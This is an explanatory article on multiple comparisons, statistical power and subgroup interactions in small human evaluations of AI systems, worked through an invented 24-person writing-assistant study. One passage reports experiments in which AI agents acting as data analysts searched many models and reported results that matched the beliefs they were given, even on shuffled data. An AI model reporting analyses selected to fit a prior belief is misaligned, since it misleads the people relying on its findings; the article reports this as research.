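# Subgroup analysis and multiple comparisons in small human evaluations of AI systems

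## What a small human evaluation measures and how a test can mislead

A human evaluation of an AI system measures how well people perform when they use the system or how they judge its output. Researchers run these studies to compare conditions, such as two versions of a system, or having the system and not having it. Many involve only a few dozen people. After the overall comparison, researchers often do subgroup analysis, which compares the conditions within parts of the data that share some property, such as the experts among the participants or the short stories among the texts. This creates a multiple comparisons problem, since each additional test is another chance to find an effect that does not exist. Small samples make this worse, because effects that reach statistical significance in a small sample tend to look larger than they are.

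### Why people, and why so few

Automatic scoring costs less than recruiting people and is good enough for many questions, but it does worse when the question is how people judge something. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and a language model rate 200 short stories, 100 by human writers and 100 by language models, without telling either who wrote what. The human raters gave the two sets nearly the same average for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The model gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. The study used a single open model as the judge, so other models may be more or less biased.

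Language models that simulate users have a related weakness. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to act as customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The models were too cooperative and gave overly generous ratings, and more capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a compromise in which a model rates every output, people rate a subsample, and a formula gives the number of human ratings a study needs.

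Human evaluations can be expensive. In an essay published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), an organiser of a laboratory trial with 153 novices says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had experience measuring how access to AI changes what people can do. Their studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, so not all samples are small. But one interviewee had settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and another pointed out that when a reviewer asks for results on a newer model, the researchers need a whole new group of participants.

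Security researchers also have to recruit and vet stand-ins, because real attackers do not volunteer. For the study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), recruiters invited over 7,000 people, vetted more than 2,000 registrants by hand and ended up with 527 usable "red teams". Laboratory work also requires someone to watch the participants, both for safety and to collect data, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

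### An invented study with 24 people

In a hypothetical study of ordinary size, researchers recruit 24 people and randomly assign 12 to version A of a writing assistant and 12 to version B. Each person writes a news report, a short story and a cover letter, in random order. A rater who does not know which version anyone used gives every text separate scores from 0 to 100 for clarity, organisation, style and originality. The researchers average each person's scores into one number.

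Suppose the averages are 60 for version A and 69 for version B. Some people write better than others whichever version they use, so some of that 9-point gap may come from who happened to land in which group. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that the version doesn't affect the scores, and calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large.

The answer depends on how much people vary. Say that within each version the personal averages have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the gap is then 10 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 4.1 points. This is the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one if the researchers repeated the study many times. The observed gap is 2.2 standard errors from zero. If the null hypothesis were true, about 4% of such studies would produce a gap at least that large in either direction, so the p-value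 is 0.04.

By convention, most researchers call an effect "significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is declaring an effect where there is none. At this threshold, a single test produces a false positive one time in twenty when the null hypothesis is true. A false negative is missing an effect that exists.

A 95% confidence interval gives more information than whether the result is statistically significant. It comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and here it runs from about 0.5 to 17.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with version B being barely better than version A or much better. If the gap had been 6 points, the p-value would have been about 0.16 and the interval −2.5 to 14.5. Reporting that result as "no difference between the versions" would be a mistake, because the interval would still include a 14-point advantage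 for version B.

### Power, and a real study of 13 students

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Suppose version B is truly better by 5 points. Dividing that by the standard deviation of 10 gives a standardised effect, written d, of 0.5, which researchers usually call medium. With 12 people per condition, the power to detect this effect is about 22%, so nearly four in five such studies would miss it. Reaching the customary 80% would take 64 people per condition. With 12, the effect would have to be about d = 1.2 or larger to reach 80% power.

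Significant results can also overstate the true advantage. In this study, a gap has to exceed roughly 8.5 points to be significant, so if version B's true advantage is 5 points, every significant result in its favour overstates it by at least 70%.

Real studies can be even smaller. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 Korean undergraduates to write argumentative essays and rate their confidence as writers. Eight did not attend or did not follow the procedure, which left 13 across four conditions. Five students had AI help on sentences, four had full AI help, two had AI help on ideas and two had none. The main comparison, full help against none, gave a standardised difference of 1.23 (Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples). Its confidence interval ran from −0.60 to 3.07, which includes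 both a moderate loss of writing confidence and a gain far larger than most interventions produce. One of the two students without AI reported particularly low scores, which pulled down the average for that condition.

Song and colleagues call the work a pilot, report all these figures and list the lack of statistical power as a limitation. But they also conclude that the design of AI assistance fundamentally shapes what learners believe about their abilities, which is too strong a claim for a study of 13 people.

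### What a p-value does not mean

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the two versions are equal, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that they are, though this is the most common misreading. That chance depends on how often effects of this kind are real. Suppose the new version is really better by 5 points in 100 of 1,000 comparisons like the invented one, and there is no difference in the other 900. At a threshold of 0.05, the 900 comparisons with no difference produce about 45 false positives. The 100 real effects, at 22% power, produce about 22 significant results. About two thirds of the significant findings are then false, even though every test worked as designed. The one-in-ten share of real effects is an assumption, and a field that tests better-grounded ideas would have a smaller share of false findings.

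With enough participants, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a small p-value does not show that an effect is large or important. It also does not give the chance that a repeat of the study would produce a significant result. If the true advantage is 5 points, a second study with 24 new people has only 22% power, regardless of the first study's result.

The 0.05 threshold is a convention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It also recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals. In the invented study, the stricter threshold would raise the gap needed for significance from 8.5 points to nearly 13 and cut the power to detect a 5-point advantage from 22% to about 5%. A stricter threshold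 therefore makes sense only with a larger or more efficient study.

### People are not texts

The sample size in the invented study is 24, the number of participants, even though there are 72 texts and 288 scores. Items from the same person, whether texts or outputs, resemble one another. For example, someone who writes a good news report tends to write a good cover letter too. Suppose single texts have a standard deviation of about 12 points and any two texts by one person correlate at 0.5, which is consistent with the figures above. An analyst who treats the 36 texts in each condition as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 4.1. The p-value for the 6-point gap would then fall from 0.16 to 0.04, only because the analyst had counted each person three times.

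Asking each person for more texts helps a little, because it averages out chance variation between texts, but not the differences between people. With 100 texts from each person, the standard error would still be about 3.6 points, whereas doubling the number of people to 48 would reduce it to 2.9 with only three texts each.

Published evaluations often combine few people with many items. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 participants evaluated 120 explanations of 40 claims. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is an extreme case. Each of its 47 raters spent about 60 hours rating 10 models' answers to 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 ratings. The study's power calculation treats the 62 questions as the sample, which is appropriate for testing whether one model would also beat another on similar questions. The study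 has 47 observations for testing whether other people would agree with these raters, and the researchers set that number by how many people could finish the work.

### One condition each, or all of them

Each person in the invented study uses one version, which is called a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, all 24 people would use both versions, and the researchers would compare each person's two scores. Differences in writing ability would then largely cancel out. Under the same assumptions, and if version B helped everyone equally, the standard error would fall from 4.1 points to about 1.4, and the power to detect a 5-point advantage would rise from 22% to about 90%.

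But each person would have to write six texts instead of three. In *CoWriter* (2026), 14 students each wrote with both a new co-writing system and a baseline. This took about five and a half hours per person, for which one of the two universities paid €100. People also carry things over from one condition to the next, such as a trick they have learned or boredom. Researchers can vary the order so that these effects fall on both conditions alike, but they cannot remove them.

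In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) assigned each of their 48 participants to one main version of an AI text editor, 16 per version, citing both effort and carry-over as reasons. Participants then tried the other two versions on short tasks, which were used only in the interviews. Separate groups are sometimes hard to avoid. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) compared two videos about an AI writing assistant, one of which also explained how it worked, and people who had seen the explanation could not then serve in the condition without it. The study had 24 people per condition, above the minimum of 19 that the researchers had calculated from an eight-person pilot, which suggested an effect of d = 0.83. Eight people give a very rough estimate, and if the true effect were 0.5, 24 per condition would give a power of only about 40%.

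### The ways to divide the data

So far the invented study has involved one comparison, between two averages, but its data allow many more. The researchers could test clarity, organisation, style and originality separately. They could also compare the versions on each scale separately for news reports, short stories and cover letters.

Researchers could also divide the participants, for example by prior use of AI, which has no natural dividing line. The 24 participants in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reported writing with AI for 0 to 40 hours a week, with an average of about five. Splitting them by whether they had ever used AI for writing would put 23 people in one group and one in the other. They could also be split at the median, into two equal groups, or at five or ten hours. Each of these splits is defensible, and each puts different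 people in the "experienced" group.

Researchers can also divide results by order, comparing texts that people wrote first with those they wrote last, or people who began with the story with those who began with the news report. In *TreeWriter* (2026), participants edited an article first and wrote an essay second, using both the new system and a control. Any difference between the two kinds of task in that study could equally be due to their order.

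Researchers may plan how to divide participants in advance or choose the division post hoc, after seeing the data, and the table of results looks the same either way. Splitting the invented study evenly by prior AI use would also leave about six people per version in each half, too few to establish that the halves differ. The human evaluation for *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), a system that predicts how well language models will perform in different languages, had four novices and four experts, and two of the experts ran out of time before answering all the questions.

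## How the number of comparisons raises the rate of false positives

At a threshold of 0.05, a test of a true null hypothesis avoids a false positive 95% of the time. If researchers run two independent tests, the chance of avoiding one in both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. With m independent tests at a threshold of α, it is (1 − α)^m. When all the null hypotheses are true, the probability of at least one false positive is therefore

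1 − (1 − α)^m

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, and the tests it covers are a family of tests.

Suppose the two versions in the invented study are equally good in every respect. Comparing them on four scales in each of three genres takes 12 tests, and the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With 14 tests, the chance exceeds 50%. If the researchers split the participants by prior AI use and run the same 12 tests in each half, they have 24 tests and a 71% chance of at least one false positive.

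Each test still has an error rate of 5%. The problem arises when researchers pick out the significant results and discuss them as if they had tested nothing else.

### Comparing several systems

Adding systems increases the number of tests faster than adding scales or genres. With k systems, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, because each system can be paired with k − 1 others and counting this way includes every pair twice. Two systems make one pair, four make six, and the ten in *Response drift across frontier large language models* make 45. If the invented study compared four versions of the assistant instead of two, testing six pairs in three genres on four scales would take 72 tests.

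| Comparisons | Tests | Chance of at least one false positive, if independent | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions, one overall score | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Two versions, four scales, three genres | 12 | 46% | 0.6 |
| The same, in each half of the participants | 24 | 71% | 1.2 |
| Four versions, four scales, three genres | 72 | 98% | 3.6 |

Pairwise testing can change a ranking even when the sample is large. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level, but only three still did after correction for the number of tests.

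### When the tests are correlated

The formula holds only if the tests are independent, meaning that a false positive in one does not change the probability of a false positive in another. Ratings of the same text are not independent, because a rater who enjoys a story will probably be generous about its clarity, style and originality alike. If the people with version B happen to be better storytellers, version B is likely to look better on all four scales. Results in the three genres are not independent either, because the same people write in all of them.

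Whatever the correlation, the family-wise error rate cannot exceed mα, the sum of the individual error rates. For 12 tests this is 60%. The sum counts a study twice if two of its tests give false positives, so it is exact only if false positives never occur together, as the statistical notes *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explain. At the other extreme, 12 tests that always agreed would amount to one test, with an error rate of 5%. The true rate for the invented study is somewhere between 5% and 60%, and the 46% from the formula is only a guide to where. (With more than 20 tests the bound passes 100% and is no help at all.)

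Positive correlation between tests usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If every pair of the 12 test results correlated at 0.5, that chance would be about 32%, and at 0.8 it would be about 19%. Comparisons between systems are also correlated, since A against B and A against C both depend on how well A happened to do. Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests produced at least one false positive in 19% of the simulations, whereas the formula for independent tests gives 26%.

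Correlated outcomes are equivalent to a smaller number of independent tests. According to *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (2023), six outcomes that correlate at 0.4 count as about 5.2 independent tests, and at 0.8 as about 2.8. Moderate correlation therefore reduces the effective number of tests only slightly.

Correlation between tests bunches false positives together without changing their average number, which is 0.6 for 12 tests. More studies have none, and those that have any tend to have several. Studies with at least one false positive have 1.3 on average if the tests are independent, and about three if the correlation is 0.8. If version B scores significantly higher on clarity, organisation and style, this is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because one lucky group of writers could produce all three results.

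If the participants are split into experienced and inexperienced users, each half contains different people, so chance variation in one half is unrelated to chance variation in the other. Even if the 12 results within each half correlated at 0.5, testing all 12 in both halves would give a family-wise error rate of about 54%, up from 32% for the undivided sample.

### One reported test, many possible ones

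The rate of false positives can rise even when researchers run and report only one test, if the data influenced which test they ran.

Suppose the researchers in the invented study look at the averages for each genre before testing anything. The largest gap is in short stories, so they test only short stories. If the largest gap had been in cover letters, they would have tested those instead. Their one test has almost the same false positive rate as testing all three genres and reporting the best result. With a correlation of 0.5 between genres, that rate is about one in eight instead of one in twenty.

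A p-value depends on what the researchers would have done with other data, because it refers to imagined repeats of the study. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best result from one who runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. They think the second situation is common and that researchers rarely notice it because they see only one dataset.

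Their hypothetical example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans when they are about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researchers can explain that men are more ideological, or if only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. They can also exclude independents, or compare partisans with everyone else. Each of these results would support the original hypothesis and call for a different test.

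Gelman and Loken also discuss two studies of the menstrual cycle published in the same psychology journal in the same year. One reported a statistically significant effect across all women, who were more likely to wear red or pink on days 6 to 14, which it defined as peak fertility, than on all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and reported a statistically significant difference between subgroups, with ovulation having opposite effects on the politics of single and married women.

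The clothing study's researchers replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. For example, an effect for pink but not red would also have fitted the theory.

This criticism can seem unfair because it concerns analyses that nobody ran. Gelman and Loken acknowledge this, but reply that anyone who relies on a p-value already accepts reasoning about data that nobody observed. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman (2016) adds that a p-value isn't valid unless one knows both which analyses the researchers ran and which they would have run with different data. That seems right, but it doesn't tell a reader how much a particular p-value understates the role of chance. To estimate that, one has to specify the choices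 and simulate them.

### How much flexibility can matter

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated how four common research choices affect the rate of false positives. They generated 15,000 random samples, starting from two conditions with 20 observations each and no true effect, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at 0.05.

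| What the researcher is free to do | Samples with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Test two outcomes that correlate at 0.5, and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
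| All four | 60.7% |

The tests in the first row are also correlated, since three independent tests would have given 14.3%. The last row assumes a researcher who keeps trying options until a result is significant or none are left, so it isn't an estimate of how often published findings are false. On the other hand, Simmons and colleagues left out many other options, such as excluding participants or using more than two outcomes.

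"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment that shows what this looks like in print. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). A song can't change anyone's date of birth. In the full experiment, 34 students took part, some of them heard a third song, and everyone answered about a dozen questions. The researchers checked the results after roughly every ten participants and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

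Splitting the sample into subgroups also raises the false positive rate. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated researchers who test everyone first and, if the result isn't significant, test two subgroups, such as men and women, separately. One such split raised the false positive rate to just over 10%, and more splits raised it further. Choosing between several ways of grouping a continuous variable, as one might with weekly hours of AI use, also raised the rate to about 10%.

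The rule for when to stop collecting data also has a large effect on the false positive rate. In Simmons and colleagues' simulations, a researcher who started with 10 observations per condition, tested again after each further observation per condition and gave up at 50 found a false effect 22% of the time. Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, started with eight observations per group and added four at a time until the result was significant or the groups reached 1,000, which gave false positives in 43% of experiments. When she added data only if the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, and stopped at 32 per group, the rate was 6.25%. Adding a few participants after a near miss therefore raises the false positive rate much less than recruiting until the result is significant, but readers can't tell which happened unless the researchers report their rule.

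### Searching on purpose and choosing in good faith

People often call all of this "p-hacking", which suggests that someone was trying to cheat. Gelman and Loken regret having called such studies "fishing expeditions", partly because researchers who know they ran only one test will conclude that the criticism does not apply to them. Simmons and colleagues, without assuming bad faith, attribute the problem to ambiguity about the right analysis combined with a wish for a significant result. They reviewed about 30 psychology articles and found cut-offs for unusually fast reaction times ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds, along with several other rules. Any of these is defensible, so a researcher can easily settle on the one that gives the better result and believe in it.

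Whether a researcher was cynical or sincere matters for judging the researcher, but it doesn't change how to interpret the p-value. If both kinds of researcher would have reported the same test from the same data, their false positive rates are the same.

Recent experiments with AI agents as data analysts make the process easier to observe, because the agents' logs contain every analysis they tried. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged over the rounds, and their choice of which model to report widened the gap further. The groups still disagreed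 when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration was unrelated to welfare attitudes. In 31 of 40 sampled reports, a majority of expert reviewers found no major error.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that beliefs alone made a fairly modest difference. One likely reason the effect was weaker than in Miao and colleagues' study is that Miao and colleagues had every agent fit 100 models before choosing, which left more room for a preference to affect the result. The problem extends to human evaluations of AI, since one of the datasets Bertran and colleagues used was METR's trial of AI coding assistance. On that dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents explicitly encouraged to look for support. Searching through many analyses used to take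 effort and now takes very little. Miao and colleagues' runs of 100 models cost about $1.68 each.

### What a small sample changes

A small sample does not by itself raise the false positive rate of a valid test. In the invented study, having 64 people per version would lower the gap needed for significance from 8.5 points to about 3.5. Chance produces larger gaps in the smaller study, but the gap needed for significance is also larger, so the false positive rate is 5% in both. In Reinagel's simulation, a single test with eight observations per group gave 495 false positives in 10,000 experiments, or about 5%.

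Large samples do not raise the rate of false positives, though some researchers have thought they do. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a published article whose authors said they had avoided an unnecessarily large sample because it might have biased them towards a false positive. The article cited *False-Positive Psychology* in support, but *False-Positive Psychology* recommends at least 20 observations per condition.

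A small sample reduces power, which lowers the share of significant results that are true. In the earlier example, where one in ten effects was real and the power was 22%, that share was about a third. With 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, 100 such hypotheses would yield on average 8 significant results from the 10 true ones and 4.5 from the 90 false ones, so 64% of the significant results would be true.

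Button (2016), in *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance*, gives the general formula. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, the share is

(power × R) / (power × R + α)

A power of 0.2 is a plausible assumption. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed a well-known survey that had put the median power of neuroscience studies at 21%, and found that power varied widely between subfields. The value of R matters at least as much. If half of the 100 hypotheses were true, 80% of the significant results would be true even at a power of 0.2. A significant result is therefore much more likely to be true when researchers test an idea with good prior evidence than when they test whatever split the dataset allows.

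Searching through many analyses doesn't always further reduce the share of significant findings that are true, because it also makes real effects easier to find. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives the example of a search that doubles both the false positive rate, to 10%, and the power, from 0.2 to 0.4. Of the 100 hypotheses, 4 true ones and 9 false ones then yield significant results, so the share is still 31%. However, there are twice as many false findings, and higher power can only partly offset larger increases because power can't exceed 1. In a study that already had a power of 0.8, doubling the false positive rate would lower the share from 64% to 53% at best. If researchers used all four of the freedoms that Simmons and colleagues simulated, about 55 of the 90 false hypotheses would yield a significant result, and at most 15% of the significant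 findings would be true.

Subgroup tests in small studies tend to have both low power and low prior odds of a real effect (R). With six people per version in each half of the invented study, the power to detect a 5-point advantage is about 12%. If one in ten of the advantages tested is real, only about one in five significant results will be true, even if the researchers test each advantage only once.

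## Why a difference between subgroups is hard to establish

Researchers who split their data usually test each subgroup separately. If version B is significantly better among experienced users but not among inexperienced ones, they may report that it helps only experienced users. That conclusion doesn't follow from the two tests, and drawing it is probably the most common error in subgroup analysis.

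Suppose the researchers repeat the invented study with 48 people, half of them experienced users of AI. Version B's advantage is 0.9 standard deviations among experienced users and 0.4 among inexperienced users, each with a standard error of 0.4. On the normal approximation, which treats the standard errors as exactly known, the p-values are about 0.02 and 0.32. But the claim that version B helps experienced users more is about the difference between the two advantages, which is 0.5. The standard error of a difference between independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. The difference is less than one standard error from zero, and its p-value is 0.38. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 1.6, so version B may help experienced users much more than inexperienced users, or somewhat less.

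Gelman and Stern (2006) stated this point in the title of their article, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In a blog post with nearly the same title, Gelman says he saw the mistake twice in a couple of weeks, in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper. The mistake can occur even when neither p-value is close to 0.05. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first result strong evidence and the second no evidence, but the difference between the estimates is only 1.1 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

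Even in a good study, chance often makes a result significant in one subgroup but not in the other when the true effect is the same in both. If version B helps everyone by 5 points and the researchers recruit 64 people per version, the overall test has 80% power. Splitting the participants into two equal subgroups leaves 32 people per version in each, and each subgroup's test has a power of only about 50%. Exactly one of the two tests will then be significant in about half of such studies. With only 24 participants in total, this happens about a fifth of the time.

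### Testing the difference itself

An interaction is a difference between subgroups in the size of an effect, and an interaction test replaces the two separate tests with one. The researchers subtract one subgroup's effect from the other's and divide by the standard error of that difference. They can get the same result from a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × version + β₂ × experience + β₃ × version × experience

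Here version is 0 for A and 1 for B, and experience is 0 for inexperienced and 1 for experienced. β₃ is the interaction.

With this coding, β₁ is version B's advantage among inexperienced people only, but researchers sometimes mistake it for the average advantage. A reader commenting on Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes an article on patient safety in which leadership had a coefficient of about +1 and its interaction with hospital size had a coefficient of about −1. The estimated effect of leadership was therefore about 1 in small hospitals and about zero in large ones. The article nevertheless concluded that leadership mattered in general, and more so in small hospitals.

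β₂ is easy to misread too. If experienced people write better than inexperienced ones with either version, this doesn't mean that version B helps them more. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, call a subgroup prognostic if its outcomes are better or worse, and predictive if its treatment effect differs.

With small samples, researchers can use permutation tests, which do not rely on a normal distribution. They subtract the average effect, shuffle the version labels thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data give an interaction as large as the real one. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, recommend these tests when the assumptions of a regression are in doubt. They also point out that when researchers test several interactions, those tests form a family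 with its own error rate. This matters because a study of one new system has one obvious overall comparison but a possible interaction for every fact recorded about the participants.

### Star signs in a heart trial

An interaction test is trustworthy only if the researchers didn't choose the subgroups by looking at the results. A well-known example comes from ISIS-2, a trial that randomly assigned about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks to aspirin or a placebo. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that 804 of the 8,587 people on aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo. To show how unreliable subgroup results are, the researchers divided the patients by star sign and grouped together the signs with the least promising results.

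| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin seemed to do nothing for people born under Libra or Gemini. Among Capricorns it seemed to halve mortality.

An interaction test comparing Libra and Gemini with the other ten signs gives a p-value below 0.01, so it would not have shown that this result was due to chance. The p-value is that low because the researchers had picked the pair with the worst results out of 66 possible pairs. Everyone knows to disregard a result about star signs, but Peto complains that doctors believe equally weak results when the subgroup sounds medical.

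He recommends giving little weight to each subgroup's own result and using the overall result as a rough guide to all of them. Partial pooling makes this idea precise. If we cannot tell from a trial with 1,820 deaths which patients benefit from aspirin, we are unlikely to learn from a study of 24 writers which of them benefit from version B.

### Four times the people, or sixteen

Suppose N people are split evenly between two versions and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each version's average rests on N/2 people, so the standard error of the overall effect is

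√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now split the participants into two equal halves by experience. There are four averages, each resting on N/4 people, and the interaction is a difference between two differences. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction, the difference in effect between subgroups, is twice that of the overall effect. In the invented study, it is 8.2 points instead of 4.1. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the overall effect, its standard error must be halved again, which brings the total to sixteen times as many people.

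In the invented study, detecting a 5-point overall advantage with 80% power takes 128 people. The same power would take 512 people for a 5-point interaction and about 2,050 for a 2.5-point interaction. Gelman (2018) shows, in the original post on the sixteenfold rule, that a study with 80% power for its overall effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. When such an interaction reaches significance, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

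The factor of sixteen depends on the interaction being half the size of the average effect. In his 2023 post, Gelman works through three cases with the same average advantage of 20:

| Effect in one half | Effect in the other half | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same |

Several readers objected that interactions need not be half the size of overall effects. Gelman agrees that this is an assumption, but thinks it a reasonable starting point when a treatment works in much the same way for everyone. It could be a poor one for AI assistance, which might save novices from errors but slow experts down. If version B raised novices' scores by 5 points and lowered experts' by 5, the overall effect would be zero and the interaction would be 10 points, which 128 people would be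 enough to detect. But researchers need a reason to expect a reversal before they count on one, because an optimistic guess about the size of the interaction can make too small a sample look sufficient.

Researchers often find an effect in one group and then run a second study to see whether it disappears in another. Calculations on the research-methods blog Data Colada show how large the second study must be. If the effect disappears completely in the new group, the interaction is as large as the original effect, so the fourfold rule applies. If the effect shrinks by only 70% and the original study had 100 people, the second needs 800.

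These figures assume that the two halves are equal in size and that everyone is classified correctly. If only 4 of the 24 participants were experts, two per version, the standard error of the interaction would rise from 8.2 points to about 11. If one person in ten in each half belongs in the other, perhaps because people misremember how many hours they use AI, the measured interaction shrinks by a fifth, and the study needs a sample more than 50% larger to compensate.

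Interactions seem to replicate badly. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) discusses an analysis of 131 attempts to repeat published experiments, most of them in psychology. Only 8 of the 41 studies of interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 others. Schweizer and Köppel think low power is the most promising explanation. Another possibility is that researchers who find no overall effect look for one in subsamples. However, 37 of the 41 interactions came from a single replication project, so part of the gap may reflect the kind of studies that project chose.

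Interactions may exist even when they are hard to establish. Gelman advises researchers to expect uncertainty about them and to stop searching for significant ones in studies that are barely large enough for the overall effect.

### When everyone writes in every genre

Genre is a property of the texts, so the same person can write in every genre. When all participants do, the fourfold rule doesn't apply. Suppose there are two genres, news reports and short stories, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores in the two. If each score has variance σ², a person's average over both genres has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The overall effect is the difference between versions in the mean of these averages.

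For the interaction, the researchers subtract each person's news report score from their short story score and compare the results between versions. The variance of this difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Both comparisons involve the same people, so the ratio of their variances is

2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ [σ²(1 + ρ)/2] = 4(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

This is the factor by which the sample has to grow to estimate the interaction as precisely as the overall effect. It is 4 when the scores are uncorrelated, the same as for two separate groups of people. It falls to 1.3 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 at ρ = 0.6, and at ρ = 0.8 the interaction is more precise than the overall effect. Correlation helps because someone who writes well in both genres has higher scores in both, and subtracting one score from the other removes this advantage.

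In the invented study, where ρ is 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two genres is 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for the difference between experienced and inexperienced people. A gap between two genres would still have to exceed 10 points to be significant. Detecting a genre interaction half the size of the overall effect would take about five times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, instead of sixteen times. With three genres, researchers can compare three pairs or run one joint test of whether version B's advantage varies between genres.

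### Exaggeration and errors of sign

The critical effect size is the smallest estimate that can be significant at a given sample size (Perugini, Gambarota and colleagues, 2025, *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values*). In the invented study, with 12 people per version, it is 8.5 points, or d = 0.85. Within each half of the participants, with six people per version, it rises to about d = 1.3. If the true effect is d = 0.5, significant estimates are on average about twice the true effect with 12 people per version and about three times the true effect with six.

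The table gives the corresponding figures in points, on the assumption that whatever is being estimated is truly 5 points.

| What the researchers estimate | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version B's advantage, everyone | 4.1 | 8.5 | 22% | under 1% |
| Version B's advantage, one half of the participants | 5.8 | 12.9 | 12% | 3% |
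| Difference in advantage between two genres | 5.0 | 10.4 | 16% | 1% |
| Difference in advantage between the halves | 8.2 | 17.0 | 9% | 6% |

An error of sign is a significant result in the wrong direction, such as a finding that version B helps experienced users more when it helps them less. If the true difference between the halves were 2.5 points instead of 5, one in five significant results would have the wrong sign, and every significant result would overstate the size of the difference at least sixfold.

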